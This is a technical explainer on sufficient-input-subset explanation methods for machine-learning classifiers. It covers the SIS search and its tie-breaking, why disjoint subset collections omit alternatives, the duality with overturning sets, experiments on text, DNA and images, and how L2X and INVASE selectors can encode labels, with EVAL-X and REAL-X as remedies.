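Raising the threshold $\tau$ makes the subsets larger and leaves less evidence for further ones. The number of subsets therefore depends partly on the user's choice of $\tau$, and comparing it between two models is only meaningful if their thresholds are comparable.

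Carter and colleagues note that the SIS search meets all three criteria for models whose output rises with a weighted sum of the features. The first subset also has the highest score of any subset of its size. For a linear model, later subsets are never smaller than earlier ones, because they must reach the same threshold with smaller contributions.

Even here, SIS does not always find as many separate subsets as possible. Without the word worth 2 points, SIS at a threshold of 7 puts the two strongest words together and returns only {5,4}, because the remaining words total 6. The same four words could instead form two subsets, {5,3} and {4,3}, that each reach the threshold.

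### When one prediction has several subsets

Carter and colleagues describe two kinds of model that show when to expect more than one subset. In the first, the score is the maximum of several scores, each computed from its own non-overlapping group of features. Each group's score reaches $\tau$, but only if all of the group's features are present. This resembles a logical OR, and SIS returns each group separately, starting with the highest-scoring one. In the second, the score is the minimum of the group scores, which resembles an AND. SIS then returns a single subset containing all the groups, because the decision requires all of them.

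If the six-feature model had only the rules {1,2} and {4,5,6}, it would be an OR of separate groups, and SIS would return both groups for instance A, where all switches are on. If the model required both groups, SIS would return {1,2,4,5,6}. The actual model also has the rule {2,3}, which shares switch 2 with {1,2}, so the OR example does not apply to it.

On instance A, the result depends on how BackSelect breaks ties. Masking any one of the six switches leaves the output at yes, so the first round is a six-way tie.

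| Switch masked first in a tie | Order of masking in the first search | First subset | Second subset | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lowest number | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | {4,5,6} | {2,3} | 1 |
| highest number | 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | {1,2} | {4,5,6} | 3 |

In the first run, BackSelect masks switches 1 and 2, which breaks both pairs but doesn't change the output, since 4, 5 and 6 still produce a yes. It masks 3 next, and the output changes to no when it masks 4. FindSIS restores 6, 5 and 4 in that order, and the output returns to yes only when all three are back. The second search can use only switches 1, 2 and 3. It masks 1 and finds {2,3}.

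The first subset in this run has three switches, although two would have been enough. If BackSelect broke every tie at random, it would find {4,5,6} first 30 per cent of the time and one of the pairs first the other 70 per cent. The full collection would always contain {4,5,6} and exactly one of the pairs, because the two pairs overlap.

Scores that vary continuously would remove most ties, but they would not guarantee that the smallest subset comes first. Suppose the model gave a score of 0.95 for {4,5,6} and 0.90 for either pair, with a threshold of 0.8. BackSelect would mask 1, 2 and 3 before the others, so the larger subset would come first every time.

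On instance B, where only switches 4, 5 and 6 are on, SIS returns {4,5,6} and stops. If switch 2 is also on, SIS returns the same subset, but L2X with $k = 1$, INVASE with $\lambda = 0.2$ and Anchors with $\tau = 0.75$ all select the irrelevant switch 2.

SIS returns no subsets for inputs where the model outputs "no", because the model also outputs "no" when the input is fully masked. Of the 29 inputs where the model outputs "yes", three have two subsets and the other 26 have one.

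### What the two propositions guarantee

FindSIS checks the first criterion directly. Carter and colleagues prove two propositions about the others.

By Proposition 1, masking any one feature of a returned subset brings the score below $\tau$. This is because BackSelect always masks the feature whose removal leaves the score highest, so if removing that feature makes the subset insufficient, removing any other does too. By the same proposition, the subset is the smallest sufficient one among those that this run of BackSelect passed through.

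Proposition 2 states that masking the whole collection brings the score below $\tau$, which is the third criterion.

The second criterion is stronger than Proposition 1, because it also rules out removing several features together. This makes a difference when a model is not monotone. Suppose a sentiment model gives these scores to parts of the phrase "good, not bad", with 0.4 when everything is masked:

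| Words left unmasked | Score |
|---|---|
| good, not, bad | 0.9 |
| not, bad | 0.6 |
| good, bad | 0.5 |
| good, not | 0.2 |
| good | 0.9 |
| not | 0.3 |
| bad | 0.1 |

With $\tau = 0.8$, BackSelect masks "good" first, because "not bad" has the highest score of the three pairs. It then masks "bad" and finally "not". FindSIS restores "not" and "bad", which score only 0.6 together, so it also restores "good" and returns all three words. Removing any one of them lowers the score below $\tau$, as expected from Proposition 1, but "good" alone would have been enough to reach it.

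The third criterion has a similar weakness. Carter and colleagues describe a collection as complete, meaning that no further sufficient subset exists outside it. A low score on the leftover features guarantees this only if the model is monotone. If the words left over from a longer review were "good" and "not", their joint score of 0.2 would end the search, even though "good" alone scores 0.9.

It is hard to say how often this happens in practice. In the beer-review experiments described below, BackSelect could mask most words without changing the prediction, and the words it masked first were generally evidence against that prediction. The score then fell quickly and steadily as BackSelect masked the last few words. This pattern is reassuring, but it covers only the subsets on the search path, and in the example above the better subset lies off the path. The handwritten 9 also shows that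 an image classifier's score can fall and then rise again.

As Bassan and colleagues suggest, searching for the smallest subset can also worsen the problem of unrealistic masked inputs. A search that tries thousands of unusual inputs has many chances to find one that the network happens to score highly.

### Why the subsets share no features

The subsets SIS finds don't overlap because its search procedure removes each one before looking for the next. Carter and colleagues rule out overlap to keep the computation manageable and to stop the list from becoming too long to interpret.

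A single instance can have exponentially many minimal subsets, but a collection without overlap cannot have more subsets than the instance has features. If every subset in the collection for a 200-word review has at least eight words, the collection has at most 25 subsets. Because the subsets do not overlap, one can also mask all the features of $S_1$ and the model will still make the same decision from $S_2$ alone.

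Neither reason implies that a model's own rules use separate features. A collection can omit a rule just because it overlaps with one already found, as happens to one of A's pairs.

### Subset lengths on beer reviews

Carter and colleagues tested SIS in 2019 on text, DNA sequences and images. For text, they trained LSTM networks to predict beer reviewers' ratings of aroma, appearance and palate on a scale from 0 to 1. A subset had to keep the score at or above a threshold of 0.85 for strongly positive predictions, and at or below 0.45 for negative ones.

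Most reviews had one or two subsets for aroma. One review of a barrel-aged barleywine had three for its positive aroma prediction. The review mentions vanilla, bourbon, maple syrup, caramel and chocolate, and praises the smell more than once, so the network could plausibly reach 0.85 from several separate groups of words.

To compare lengths, the researchers replaced BackSelect's ranking with rankings from other methods and then ran FindSIS as usual. Every resulting subset was therefore sufficient, and only the order in which FindSIS restored the words differed. One ranking came from LIME and another from integrated gradients, which adds up the gradient of the score along a path from a baseline input to the instance. A third came from masking each word once in the full review and ranking the words by how much the score fell. The table gives the median and maximum subset length as percentages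 of the review.

| Source of the ranking | Aroma | Appearance | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIS | 3.9 / 17.3 | 2.6 / 10.6 | 2.4 / 13.7 |
| Masking each word once | 5.1 / 18.3 | 3.0 / 14.9 | 2.8 / 11.8 |
| LIME | 7.2 / 84.0 | 3.7 / 98.2 | 3.0 / 57.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 7.7 / 89.7 | 3.7 / 89.3 | 3.2 / 56.1 |

SIS had the shortest median subset in all three tasks. The difference from LIME and integrated gradients was largest for aroma, where the SIS median was about half as long. The maximum lengths differ even more. If a ranking puts one essential word near the bottom, FindSIS has to restore nearly every word above it, so a subset can include 98 per cent of a review.

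The comparison favors SIS, since BackSelect ranks words by the same masked score that FindSIS then tests. LIME and integrated gradients assign importance scores for a different purpose, and LIME removed words from the text while SIS replaced them with an average. The third ranking is a fairer comparison, and it came much closer to SIS. It needs one evaluation per word, so a 200-word review takes 200 evaluations, compared with about 20,000 for BackSelect. For appearance and palate, BackSelect's extra computation shortened the median subset by less than 0.5% of the text.

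However, the single-mask ranking can fail completely when a prediction has several separate reasons. Masking any one switch of instance A changes nothing, so all six get an importance of zero and their order is arbitrary. BackSelect avoids this problem because it remeasures the effects after each removal.

Carter and colleagues also had the other methods select the same number of words as SIS, without requiring those words to be sufficient. The score from the selected words was often far below the threshold.

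In another test, the network received only the sentences that human annotators had marked as describing the aroma. These were often not enough to reproduce its original prediction. For one review, the score fell by 0.304 from 0.928. When the marked sentences did preserve the score, the SIS subsets were more likely to lie within them (the correlation was 0.49). This is consistent with SIS reflecting the network's behaviour rather than a reader's view of which passage is relevant, though a correlation of 0.49 leaves many exceptions.

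### DNA sequences and handwritten digits

The DNA experiment covered 422 datasets, each for a different transcription factor, a protein that binds to DNA and helps control which genes are active. For each dataset, Carter and colleagues trained a convolutional network to predict whether the protein would bind to a sequence of 101 bases. They set $\tau$ at the 90th percentile of each network's predictions on the test sequences, so SIS explained only the tenth of sequences with the highest predictions. To mask a position, they gave equal weight to all four bases.

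Most sequences had only one subset, possibly because a typical sequence contains a single binding site. The high threshold may also have contributed, since a sequence that barely meets it has little evidence left for a second subset. The experiment used one threshold per dataset, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Subsets built from integrated gradients were again significantly longer than the SIS subsets. This task also had an outside standard, a database of known binding patterns called JASPAR. The SIS subsets matched these patterns more closely than the other methods' selections did. This match is better evidence than length alone, because a short subset could still be meaningless.

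Carter and colleagues applied SIS to a convolutional network that classified MNIST handwritten digits with 99.1 per cent test accuracy. With $\tau = 0.7$, SIS could explain nearly every test image. They then altered a 9 slightly so that the network confidently classified it as a 4. The alteration was hard to interpret by eye, but the subsets SIS found in the altered image contained shapes like those it found in real 4s. They also grouped subsets from many inputs to compare what different networks had learned.

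### A faster search with gradients

The original search is impractical for large images because the number of evaluations grows with the square of the number of features. A 299 by 299 ImageNet image has 89,401 features if each pixel is one feature, and finding a single subset would take about four billion evaluations. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) introduced a faster version, Batched Gradient SIS.

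It changes BackSelect in two ways. First, it computes the gradient of the score with respect to the mask, which estimates in one step how masking each pixel would change the score, instead of trying every remaining pixel. Second, it masks a batch of pixels at once, starting with those whose masking should lower the score least or raise it most. With batches of 100, finding one subset of an ImageNet picture takes roughly 900 gradient computations. Processing 32 pictures took one to two minutes on ten graphics processors.

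FindSIS still checks the score on the masked picture, so every subset it returns is sufficient. But it now restores 100 pixels at a time, and neither procedure tests removing each pixel separately, so the subsets can be larger than those of the original search. The guarantee in Proposition 1 no longer holds.

The same work shows that order dependence affects real networks too. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the original BackSelect kept unusually many pixels along the bottom edge for a ResNet20 network. The researchers suspected tie-breaking, so they added slight random noise to the scores and repeated the search three times on each of 1,000 images. The selected pixels were then concentrated near the centre.

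Changing the search method had a similar effect. The gradient version, set to mask one pixel at a time, selected many more pixels near the edges for ResNet18 than the original search did. Carter and colleagues argue that both results are accurate because the network's score shows that each subset is sufficient. They are right about sufficiency, but a map of the selected pixels is a poor guide to which part of an image a network depends on most if changing the search can move those pixels from the centre to the edge.

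With a fixed rule for breaking ties, SIS returns the same collection every time, whereas Anchors samples randomly and can return different answers from run to run. Rerunning SIS therefore doesn't show the user whether a different search order would have produced other subsets. Breaking ties at random, as in the ResNet20 test, is a simple way to check this when scores are equal. It doesn't help when one score is slightly higher, because the search still makes the same choice every time.

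### Later uses on proteins and code

SIS needs only a model's scores and a suitable mask, so researchers have applied it in other fields. *Critiquing Protein Family Classification Models Using Sufficient Input Subsets* (2020) extends it to networks that assign proteins to families, to check whether these networks rely on the underlying biology or on peculiarities of the dataset.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?*, applied SIS to three tasks, with two models for each: code search (finding code that matches a description), summarizing code in words, and detecting duplicate bug reports. They trained models on the sufficient subsets that SIS found and compared them with models trained on the full inputs. On duplicate bug reports, every measure was lower with the subsets, but by no more than 10 percentage points.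 On code search, the results were similar to those with the full inputs.

The subsets were often unreadable. For example, SIS kept only the fragments "red" and "lin" from the query "Read a text file line by line". Li and colleagues conclude that the models rely on statistical patterns in the data and do not understand the tasks. The fragments are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because they also depend on what counts as a feature. Because the search could mask parts of words, it could keep fragments where a search over whole words would have had to keep "read" or "line" intact. Training a new model on the subsets tests whether they contain enough information to learn the task, not whether the original model used only that information.

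## Overlapping subsets that a disjoint collection leaves out

In instance A, where all six switches are on, every switch belongs to at least one of the minimal sufficient subsets {1,2}, {2,3} and {4,5,6}. A collection from SIS omits either switch 1 or switch 3, because its subsets must be disjoint and both pairs contain switch 2. A user who sees {2,3} and {4,5,6} might conclude that switch 1 was irrelevant, although it could replace switch 3 in the first subset.

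A method could return one minimal subset, a list of minimal subsets that share no feature, or all the minimal subsets. L2X, INVASE and Anchors return a single subset, and SIS returns a disjoint list, though not always the longest possible list.

### Nine switches and a majority vote

A disjoint list can omit much more than one switch. Suppose a model with nine switches outputs yes if at least five are on, and all nine are on in the instance being explained. Masking again means switching off. Any five switches are sufficient and no four are, so the minimal subsets are the 126 possible sets of five. Any two of these sets share at least one switch, so a disjoint collection can contain only one of them.

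How SIS breaks ties determines which subset it returns. It returns {5,6,7,8,9} if it masks the lowest-numbered switch first, and {1,2,3,4,5} if it masks the highest-numbered first. Only switch 5 is in both. In either case, the search then ends because the four remaining switches are not enough for a yes.

The model can be simple, with a score equal to the number of switches that are on and a threshold of five. SIS meets all three of its criteria for this kind of weighted-sum model. A sentiment model that adds up nine equally positive words would behave the same way. Any disjoint collection would omit at least 125 subsets, so the omission is not a failure of the greedy search.

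### Two claims about completeness

Carter and colleagues claim that "there exists no additional SIS outside of this collection", where an SIS is a single minimal sufficient subset. This is false if "outside" means "not in the collection". In the majority example, {1,2,3,4,5} is an SIS, but the collection contains only {5,6,7,8,9}.

The claim is true in the narrower sense that no further subset can be made entirely from unused features, because the four remaining switches give a no. Even this holds in general only for monotone models.

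Carter and colleagues also claim that the values responsible for the decision must lie within the collection. Their argument starts from the facts that the full instance reaches the threshold and that it no longer does once the whole collection is masked. Both are true of the majority model, where masking {5,6,7,8,9} leaves four switches on and changes the output to no.

This conclusion does not follow, because masking {1,2,3,4,5} also changes the output to no. By the same argument, the responsible values would have to lie within that set too, which leaves only switch 5. But masking {1,2,3,4,6} also changes the output, and that set does not contain switch 5, so no switch could be responsible. The nine switches have identical roles in this model, and the argument singles out five of them only because of how the search broke ties.

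For a monotone model, masking the collection shows that every sufficient subset has at least one feature in the collection. A sufficient subset with none would remain unmasked and keep the output at yes. The overlap can be small, however. Of the 125 subsets that the collection {5,6,7,8,9} omits, five share only one switch with it and another 40 share two.

Both claims hold in the stronger sense when a monotone model's reasons use separate features, as in an OR of non-overlapping groups. But the user cannot tell from the collection whether the reasons share features.

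### Sets of features that overturn a prediction

One can also describe the same prediction by its *overturning sets*, the minimal sets of features whose masking changes it. Changing A's yes to a no requires masking at least one feature from each of the two pairs and from the triple, so the overturning sets are {2,4}, {2,5}, {2,6}, {1,3,4}, {1,3,5} and {1,3,6}.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved that each of these two families determines the other. The minimal sufficient subsets are exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with every overturning set, and the same holds with the two families swapped. Their proof adapts a result by Reiter from the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems. They call sufficient subsets "abductive" explanations, which answer "why?", and overturning sets "contrastive" explanations, which answer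 "why not something else?".

If the complement of a set $C$ contains a sufficient subset, masking $C$ does not change the prediction. Masking $C$ therefore changes the prediction only if $C$ contains at least one feature from every sufficient subset. Conversely, a set $S$ is sufficient only if masking all other features does not change the prediction, which requires every overturning set to contain a feature in $S$.

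This argument assumes that a sufficient subset stays sufficient when features are added to it. The strict test that Ignatiev and colleagues use guarantees this, because it lets the freed features take any value. For A, the off mask agrees with the strict test because A is monotone, so a yes that survives switching the freed features off also survives any other values they could take. For other models, a fixed mask can break the duality. In the phrase "good, not bad" from the discussion of SIS, "good" alone reached the threshold of 0.8, but masking any one of the three words brought the score below it. Each word is therefore an overturning set by itself, and a set that intersects every overturning set must contain all three words, whereas the minimal sufficient subset is just "good".

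The duality can reveal subsets that are easy to overlook. Ignatiev and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a textbook decision tree that predicts whether a user will read or skip a book. The user skips long items and reads short ones if the thread is new or the author is known. For a short item in a new thread by a known author, they name {short, new thread} as the only minimal sufficient subset, but {short, known author} is also sufficient, since the user reads every short item by a known author. The overturning sets are {length} and {thread, author}, and these two subsets are the minimal sets that intersect both. A disjoint collection would also miss one of them, because both include length.

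### Features in every, some or no minimal subset

A user who does not want the full list may still want to know whether a particular feature belongs to every minimal subset, to some but not all of them, or to none. *Complexity of Faceted Explanations in Propositional Abduction* (2025), which studies explanations in logic rather than explanations of classifiers, calls a variable *necessary* if it is in all minimal explanations and *relevant* if it is in at least one. The table sorts the features of instance A, instance B (only 4, 5 and 6 on) and the majority example into these three groups.

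| Instance | Minimal subsets | In every one | In some but not all | In none | Longest disjoint list | Fewest masked features that change the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | none | 1 to 6 | none | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 4, 5, 6 | none | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | 126 | none | 1 to 9 | none | 1 | 5 |

SIS returns a single subset for both B and the majority example, so its output doesn't show whether the features in that subset are replaceable. In B, they are all indispensable, and the features outside the subset have no effect. In the majority example, any feature outside the subset could replace any feature in it.

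The last two columns are related because an overturning set needs a separate feature for each subset in a disjoint list, so it has at least as many features as the list has subsets. The length of an SIS-collection is therefore a lower bound on how many features one must mask to change a monotone model's decision. The bound is loose in the majority example, where the list has one entry but changing the output requires masking five switches.

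As Ignatiev and colleagues point out, a feature is in every minimal subset exactly when it is an overturning set by itself. For a monotone model with a fixed mask, masking each feature once finds all such features. This takes 200 evaluations for a 200-word review. The single-mask ranking in the SIS experiments fails on A because it detects features that are in every minimal subset, and A has none.

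Ignatiev and colleagues applied the idea to a boosted-tree model that distinguished real MNIST digits from fakes produced by a generative network. For one real 6, changing a single pixel near the edge could change the prediction, and the same was true of many other pixels. The generative network tended to leave a few grey pixels along the edges of its images, and the classifier had apparently learned to use them as a cue. Every minimal sufficient subset for the 6 contains all the pixels that could change the prediction on their own, and the researchers could establish this without listing any sufficient subsets.

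It is harder to tell whether a feature is in some minimal sufficient subset or in none, since this may require searching through many subsets. By the duality, a feature is in some minimal sufficient subset exactly when it is in some overturning set, so the search can use either kind of set. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states this result for classifiers in general.

### Listing every minimal subset

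The duality also gives a procedure for listing all the minimal sufficient subsets. Each step chooses a minimal set of features that intersects every overturning set found so far. If this candidate is sufficient, it is a minimal sufficient subset, because any smaller part of it would miss a known overturning set. Otherwise, the features outside it contain a new overturning set to add to those already found. The list of sufficient subsets is complete once it contains every such candidate.

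Suppose the search has found the overturning sets {2,4}, {1,3,4} and {2,5} for A. The set {4,5} intersects all three but is not sufficient, so the remaining switches 1, 2, 3 and 6 contain a new overturning set, {2,6}. The set {1,2} intersects all four and is sufficient, so the search adds it to the list of sufficient sets.

Ignatiev and colleagues used the duality, with the strict test, to find both families for every instance in six tabular datasets. Their models were boosted ensembles with 50 trees per class and a depth of three.

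| Dataset | Minimal sufficient subsets per instance | Overturning sets per instance | Seconds per instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Compas | 2.5 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| Spambase | 8.1 | 10.6 | 2.9 |
| Adult | 9.4 | 11.9 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism | 16.4 | 21.1 | 1.0 |
| German | 59.2 | 66.8 | 16.9 |

All the values are averages. The slowest instance took 193 seconds. A method that returns one subset omits at most one or two others for a typical loan in the Lending data, but more than 50 for a typical instance in the German data.

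Disjoint lists would recover few of these subsets. Ignatiev and colleagues report that overturning sets often consist of a single feature. Whenever one does, that feature is in every minimal subset, so any two minimal subsets overlap and a disjoint collection can contain only one, however many exist. They did not run SIS on these models, and SIS uses a weaker test of sufficiency, so their numbers do not carry over directly. Their results still show that heavy overlap is common in at least one widely used type of model and is not confined to constructed examples.

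The experiment covers only small tree ensembles, for which a solver can check sufficiency quickly, but the check can be harder for other models. For nearest-neighbour classifiers on yes/no features, *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) shows that checking a single subset is fast when the classifier uses one neighbour but coNP-complete when it uses three or any larger odd number. A search that runs this check at every step faces the same difficulty.

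Similar work continues outside classification. *Sufficient Explanations in Databases and their Connections to Database Repairs* (2025) uses logic programs to compute every minimal set of database records that is sufficient for a query's answer. A user can then ask which records are in all of these sets and which are in only some, without reading through the sets.

### Overlapping regions of an image

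Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, looked for several sufficient regions in each picture. They divided each of the 50,000 pictures in the ImageNet validation set into a grid of 49 patches and masked the patches outside a region with zeros. A region counted as sufficient if VGGNet, a convolutional network, gave it at least 90 per cent of the confidence it gave the whole picture. Removing any one of the region's patches also had to bring the confidence below that level.

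One search tried all combinations of up to ten patches that a saliency map rated most relevant. The other, a beam search, grew regions by adding patches. It found a sufficient region of ten patches or fewer, roughly a fifth of the picture's area, in about 80 per cent of the pictures.

The researchers then counted how many regions they could find in each picture if no two shared a patch, and how many if any two could share at most one.

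| Search | Average number with no shared patch | Average number with at most one shared patch |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of ten patches | 1.56 | 3.16 |
| Beam search, width 3 | 1.72 | 4.18 |
| Beam search, width 15 | 1.87 | 4.51 |

Allowing an overlap of one patch, about 2 per cent of the picture, more than doubled the average number of regions in every row. The exact averages are doubtful, though. The paper gives two as the most common number of disjoint regions for the widest beam, but in a separate breakdown 79 per cent of pictures have just one, and these figures cannot both describe the same pictures. The breakdown still supports the main finding, since the share of pictures with two to five regions rises from 18 to 31 per cent when regions can share a patch. Even this undercounts the alternatives, because regions that share two or more patches do not count as different.

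Shitole and colleagues developed *structured attention graphs* to present several regions together. A graph starts with three sufficient regions, selected by a greedy procedure that keeps their overlap as small as possible. Below each region, it shows smaller versions with one patch removed, then two, and so on, along with the network's confidence for each. The graph stops expanding a version when the confidence falls below 40 per cent. A large drop after removing one patch shows that the patch mattered in that combination.

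In a user study, 60 students saw two versions of a picture with different parts covered and judged which one the network would classify more confidently. Students who had the graphs answered 8.6 out of ten questions correctly on average. Those who had heatmaps from one of two standard methods averaged 5.4 and 5.3, hardly better than guessing. Graph users were also less confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, while heatmap users were about equally confident in both. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a later summary of this work, reports that accuracy rose from 57 per cent without an explanation to 86 per cent with a graph, while heatmaps slightly lowered it.

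The study supports a slightly weaker conclusion than the summary's claim that users benefit from seeing all the explanations, because each graph started from only three regions. The questions also concerned pictures with several sufficient regions, where heatmaps are weakest, and asked about covered-up pictures, which are close to what the graphs display.

A follow-up with 40 more students separated some of these effects. One group saw the sufficient regions without the graph beneath them, and the other saw the graph but could not click to highlight the relevant parts. Both groups scored significantly lower than users of the full version. Besides a list of alternative regions, users therefore needed to see how the regions were related and what happened when a patch was missing. However, the graphs took longer to read than heatmaps.

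### Frequencies and groups of redundant features

A list of subsets can also be condensed into one number per feature. Amoukou and Brunel (2021), in *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules*, use a random forest to estimate the probability that the output stays the same when a subset of features is fixed. They look for all the minimal subsets for which this probability is at least 0.9, then report how often each feature occurs in the list. To keep the search feasible, they consider only the ten features the forest uses most, which leaves 1,024 subsets to try.

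At this level, A has its usual three minimal subsets. Amoukou and Brunel allow the frequencies to come from either all the minimal subsets or only the smallest ones.

| Switch | Share of all minimal subsets | Share of smallest subsets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 (each) | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 4, 5 and 6 (each) | 1/3 | 0 |

They take a value of 1 to mean that the prediction requires the feature. This is right for a complete list under the strict test, but not if the list contains only the smallest subsets. Switch 2 is in both of A's smallest subsets, yet the output is still yes without it, because switches 4, 5 and 6 are on.

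The frequencies avoid the arbitrary omissions of a disjoint list. In the majority example, every switch has the same value, 5/9, as it should. But the frequencies do not show which features are sufficient together. In the complete list for A, switches 1 and 4 both have a value of 1/3, although switch 1 needs only switch 2, while switch 4 needs both 5 and 6. The main comparison with SHAP values also does not test what the frequencies add when there are several subsets, because it uses a simulated regression problem with 100 features in which each instance compared has a single sufficient subset of three features.

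Another way to shorten the list is to group features that can replace one another. For example, A's two pairs amount to "switch 2, and either 1 or 3". *Instance-wise Feature Grouping* (Masoomi, Wu and colleagues, 2020) trains a network to divide each instance's features into $k$ groups and select the $m$ most important groups. Ordinary feature selection keeps one of two redundant genes and drops the other, which the method aims to avoid because a biologist may want to see both.

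They define redundancy through mutual information. A feature $X_j$ is redundant for predicting the label $Y$, given other variables $Z$, if it carries information about $Y$ on its own but none once $Z$ is known:

$$I(X_j; Y) \ne 0 \quad \text{and} \quad I(X_j; Y \mid Z) = 0.$$

A parallel definition replaces $Y$ with the full set of features. It identifies features that one could reconstruct from the others.

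These definitions average over the whole dataset, so a feature can be replaceable in one instance without being redundant under them. Switch 3 is not redundant given switches 1 and 2, because it decides the output on some inputs where 2 is on and 1 is off, but in A, where 1 is on, it adds nothing to the pair {1,2}. The groups also cannot overlap, which limits the alternatives they can represent. In the majority example, dividing the nine switches into five groups and taking one from each gives at most 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 1 = 16 of the 126 subsets.

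*Instance-wise Feature Grouping* (Masoomi and colleagues, 2020) formed two groups of pixels for each image of a handwritten digit and kept one. With ten classes of digits, a classifier that used the kept group was right 91.6 per cent of the time, compared with 80.5 per cent for L2X and 77.9 per cent for INVASE. L2X was slightly better at distinguishing a 3 from an 8, with 97.1 per cent against 96.7. Since the two groups together contain every pixel, the kept group may be large. Accuracy also does not show whether the pixels in a group could replace one another. In the reviews that NeurIPS published with the paper, one reviewer similarly objected that nothing in the gene-expression results established that the groups for individual patients were meaningful.

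### Long lists and shorter descriptions

The main argument for leaving subsets out is that people cannot read them all. A majority model with 21 switches instead of nine has 352,716 minimal subsets. Carter and colleagues ruled out overlap partly for this reason, and Shitole and colleagues limited their graphs to three starting regions to avoid overwhelming users. Another reviewer of the grouping method worried that even one set of groups per instance could be too much to take in. Amoukou and Brunel point out that one subset tells the user too little, while all of them together are too complicated to interpret.

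This is a good reason to show a selection, but not to present it as complete. An SIS-collection could come with a note that other subsets may exist and may use features outside the collection. Checking for features that are in every minimal subset would take only one extra evaluation per feature and, for a monotone model, would distinguish B from the majority example.

A long list of minimal sufficient subsets may also be equivalent to a short list of overturning sets. Suppose a model has ten pairs of switches and outputs yes if at least one switch in every pair is on. When all 20 are on, there are 1,024 minimal sufficient subsets, each made by choosing one switch from every pair. A disjoint collection can contain only two of them. But the only overturning sets are the ten pairs, and by the duality they determine all 1,024 subsets.

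Decision trees have this advantage in general. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* shows that one can compute all of an instance's overturning sets in polynomial time, however many minimal sufficient subsets it has. For each leaf with a different output, one lists the features that keep the instance from reaching it, then discards any list that contains another, so there are at most as many overturning sets as such leaves. Finding the smallest sufficient subset from these sets is still NP-hard, but *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that modern solvers can often do it in practice, and that computing the overturning sets first is often faster than searching for the subset directly.

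Going through the overturning sets does not always give a shorter list. In the majority example, the overturning sets are also all the sets of five switches, so both families have 126 members. The phrase "any five of the nine" describes them completely, but a method that returns only subsets cannot return that description.

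## Selectors that reveal the answer by which features they pick

The subsets that L2X and INVASE return might not be sufficient. The six-feature example assumed an ideal predictor, which gives the right probabilities for every subset. A real predictor trains together with the selector, and the two networks can become very accurate without using the selected values.

Suppose L2X explains a model that labels film reviews "positive" or "negative", with $k = 1$. The selector keeps the first word of every review labeled positive and the last word of every review labeled negative. L2X sets all the other words to zero, so the predictor can detect the position of the remaining word. It learns to output "positive" when that word comes first and "negative" when it comes last, so it is always right, even when the word given as the explanation for a positive review is "the".

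In encoding, the predictor gets the answer from which features the selector picks, not from their values. This can happen because the selector takes the whole instance as input and can compute the answer, while the predictor adapts during training to any pattern in the selections. The training loss depends only on how good the predictions are, so high accuracy does not show that the selected values carry the information.

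Encoding can have a lower loss than a correct explanation. In the six-feature example, suppose INVASE's selector keeps switch 1 whenever the output is yes and nothing when it is no. The predictor can then get every output right, and since the output is yes for 29 of the 64 inputs, the average penalty is $0.45\lambda$. Smallest sufficient subsets have 2.19 features on average, so their penalty is $2.19\lambda$, nearly five times as much. Lowering $\lambda$ does not change this ratio.

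### How subset size affects encoding

A small subset size does not prevent encoding, because a selector that keeps only one feature can still signal the class by which feature it picks. *Have We Learned to Explain?* proves that if the input determines the label and there are at most as many classes as features, the best solution under a size penalty keeps at most one feature per instance. An MNIST image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and encoding the digit requires only ten different pixel positions, one for each class.

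If the label is uncertain, the selector can encode a probability instead of a class. There are 307,721 ways to select at most two of 784 pixels, so the choice of pixels can encode that many different predictions.

When the subset size is fixed, the incentive to encode is strongest if $k$ is too small. At $k = 1$, no single switch in the six-feature example guarantees a yes, so an honest selection leaves the answer uncertain, while encoding reveals it. At $k = 3$, every input has a sufficient subset, so both strategies can reach zero loss and L2X's objective does not favor either. Encoding is impossible only when $k$ equals the total number of features, because only one subset is then possible.

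When the subset size can vary, the number of selected features can also indicate the class. INVASE's penalty on subset size also favors encoding the answer in the selection when an explanation without encoding would be very short. If the output is the state of switch 1, a selector that doesn't encode the answer keeps that switch for every input. Keeping it only when it is on halves the average penalty, and the predictor can treat an empty selection as "off".

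*Have We Learned to Explain?* found this use of subset size in BASE-X, a comparison method that trains its selector and predictor together, as INVASE does. For the digits 1 and 7, BASE-X selected only a few pixels or none.

### Predictors trained on random subsets

Training a new predictor on a selector's subsets does not detect encoding, because the new predictor can also learn to infer the answer from which features were selected. This problem affects any result obtained by training a model on selected features, including the comparison by Li and colleagues, who trained new models on SIS subsets.

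EVAL-X, an evaluation method from 2021, avoids this by training its predictor on random subsets that include each feature with probability one half, regardless of the instance. The choice of features therefore contains no information about the label. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the predictor learns the probability of each label given the values of any subset. EVAL-X then measures the predictor's accuracy on the selector's subsets.

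REAL-X trains a selector using the same kind of predictor. The selector maximizes this predictor's accuracy minus a penalty for each selected feature, as in INVASE. The predictor never trains on the selector's choices, so the two networks cannot jointly learn to encode the answer in which features are selected.

The table shows results on MNIST digits. For each method, the researchers chose the setting that selected the fewest pixels while keeping accuracy within five percentage points of the 97.8 per cent achieved by a model that used the whole image.

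| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

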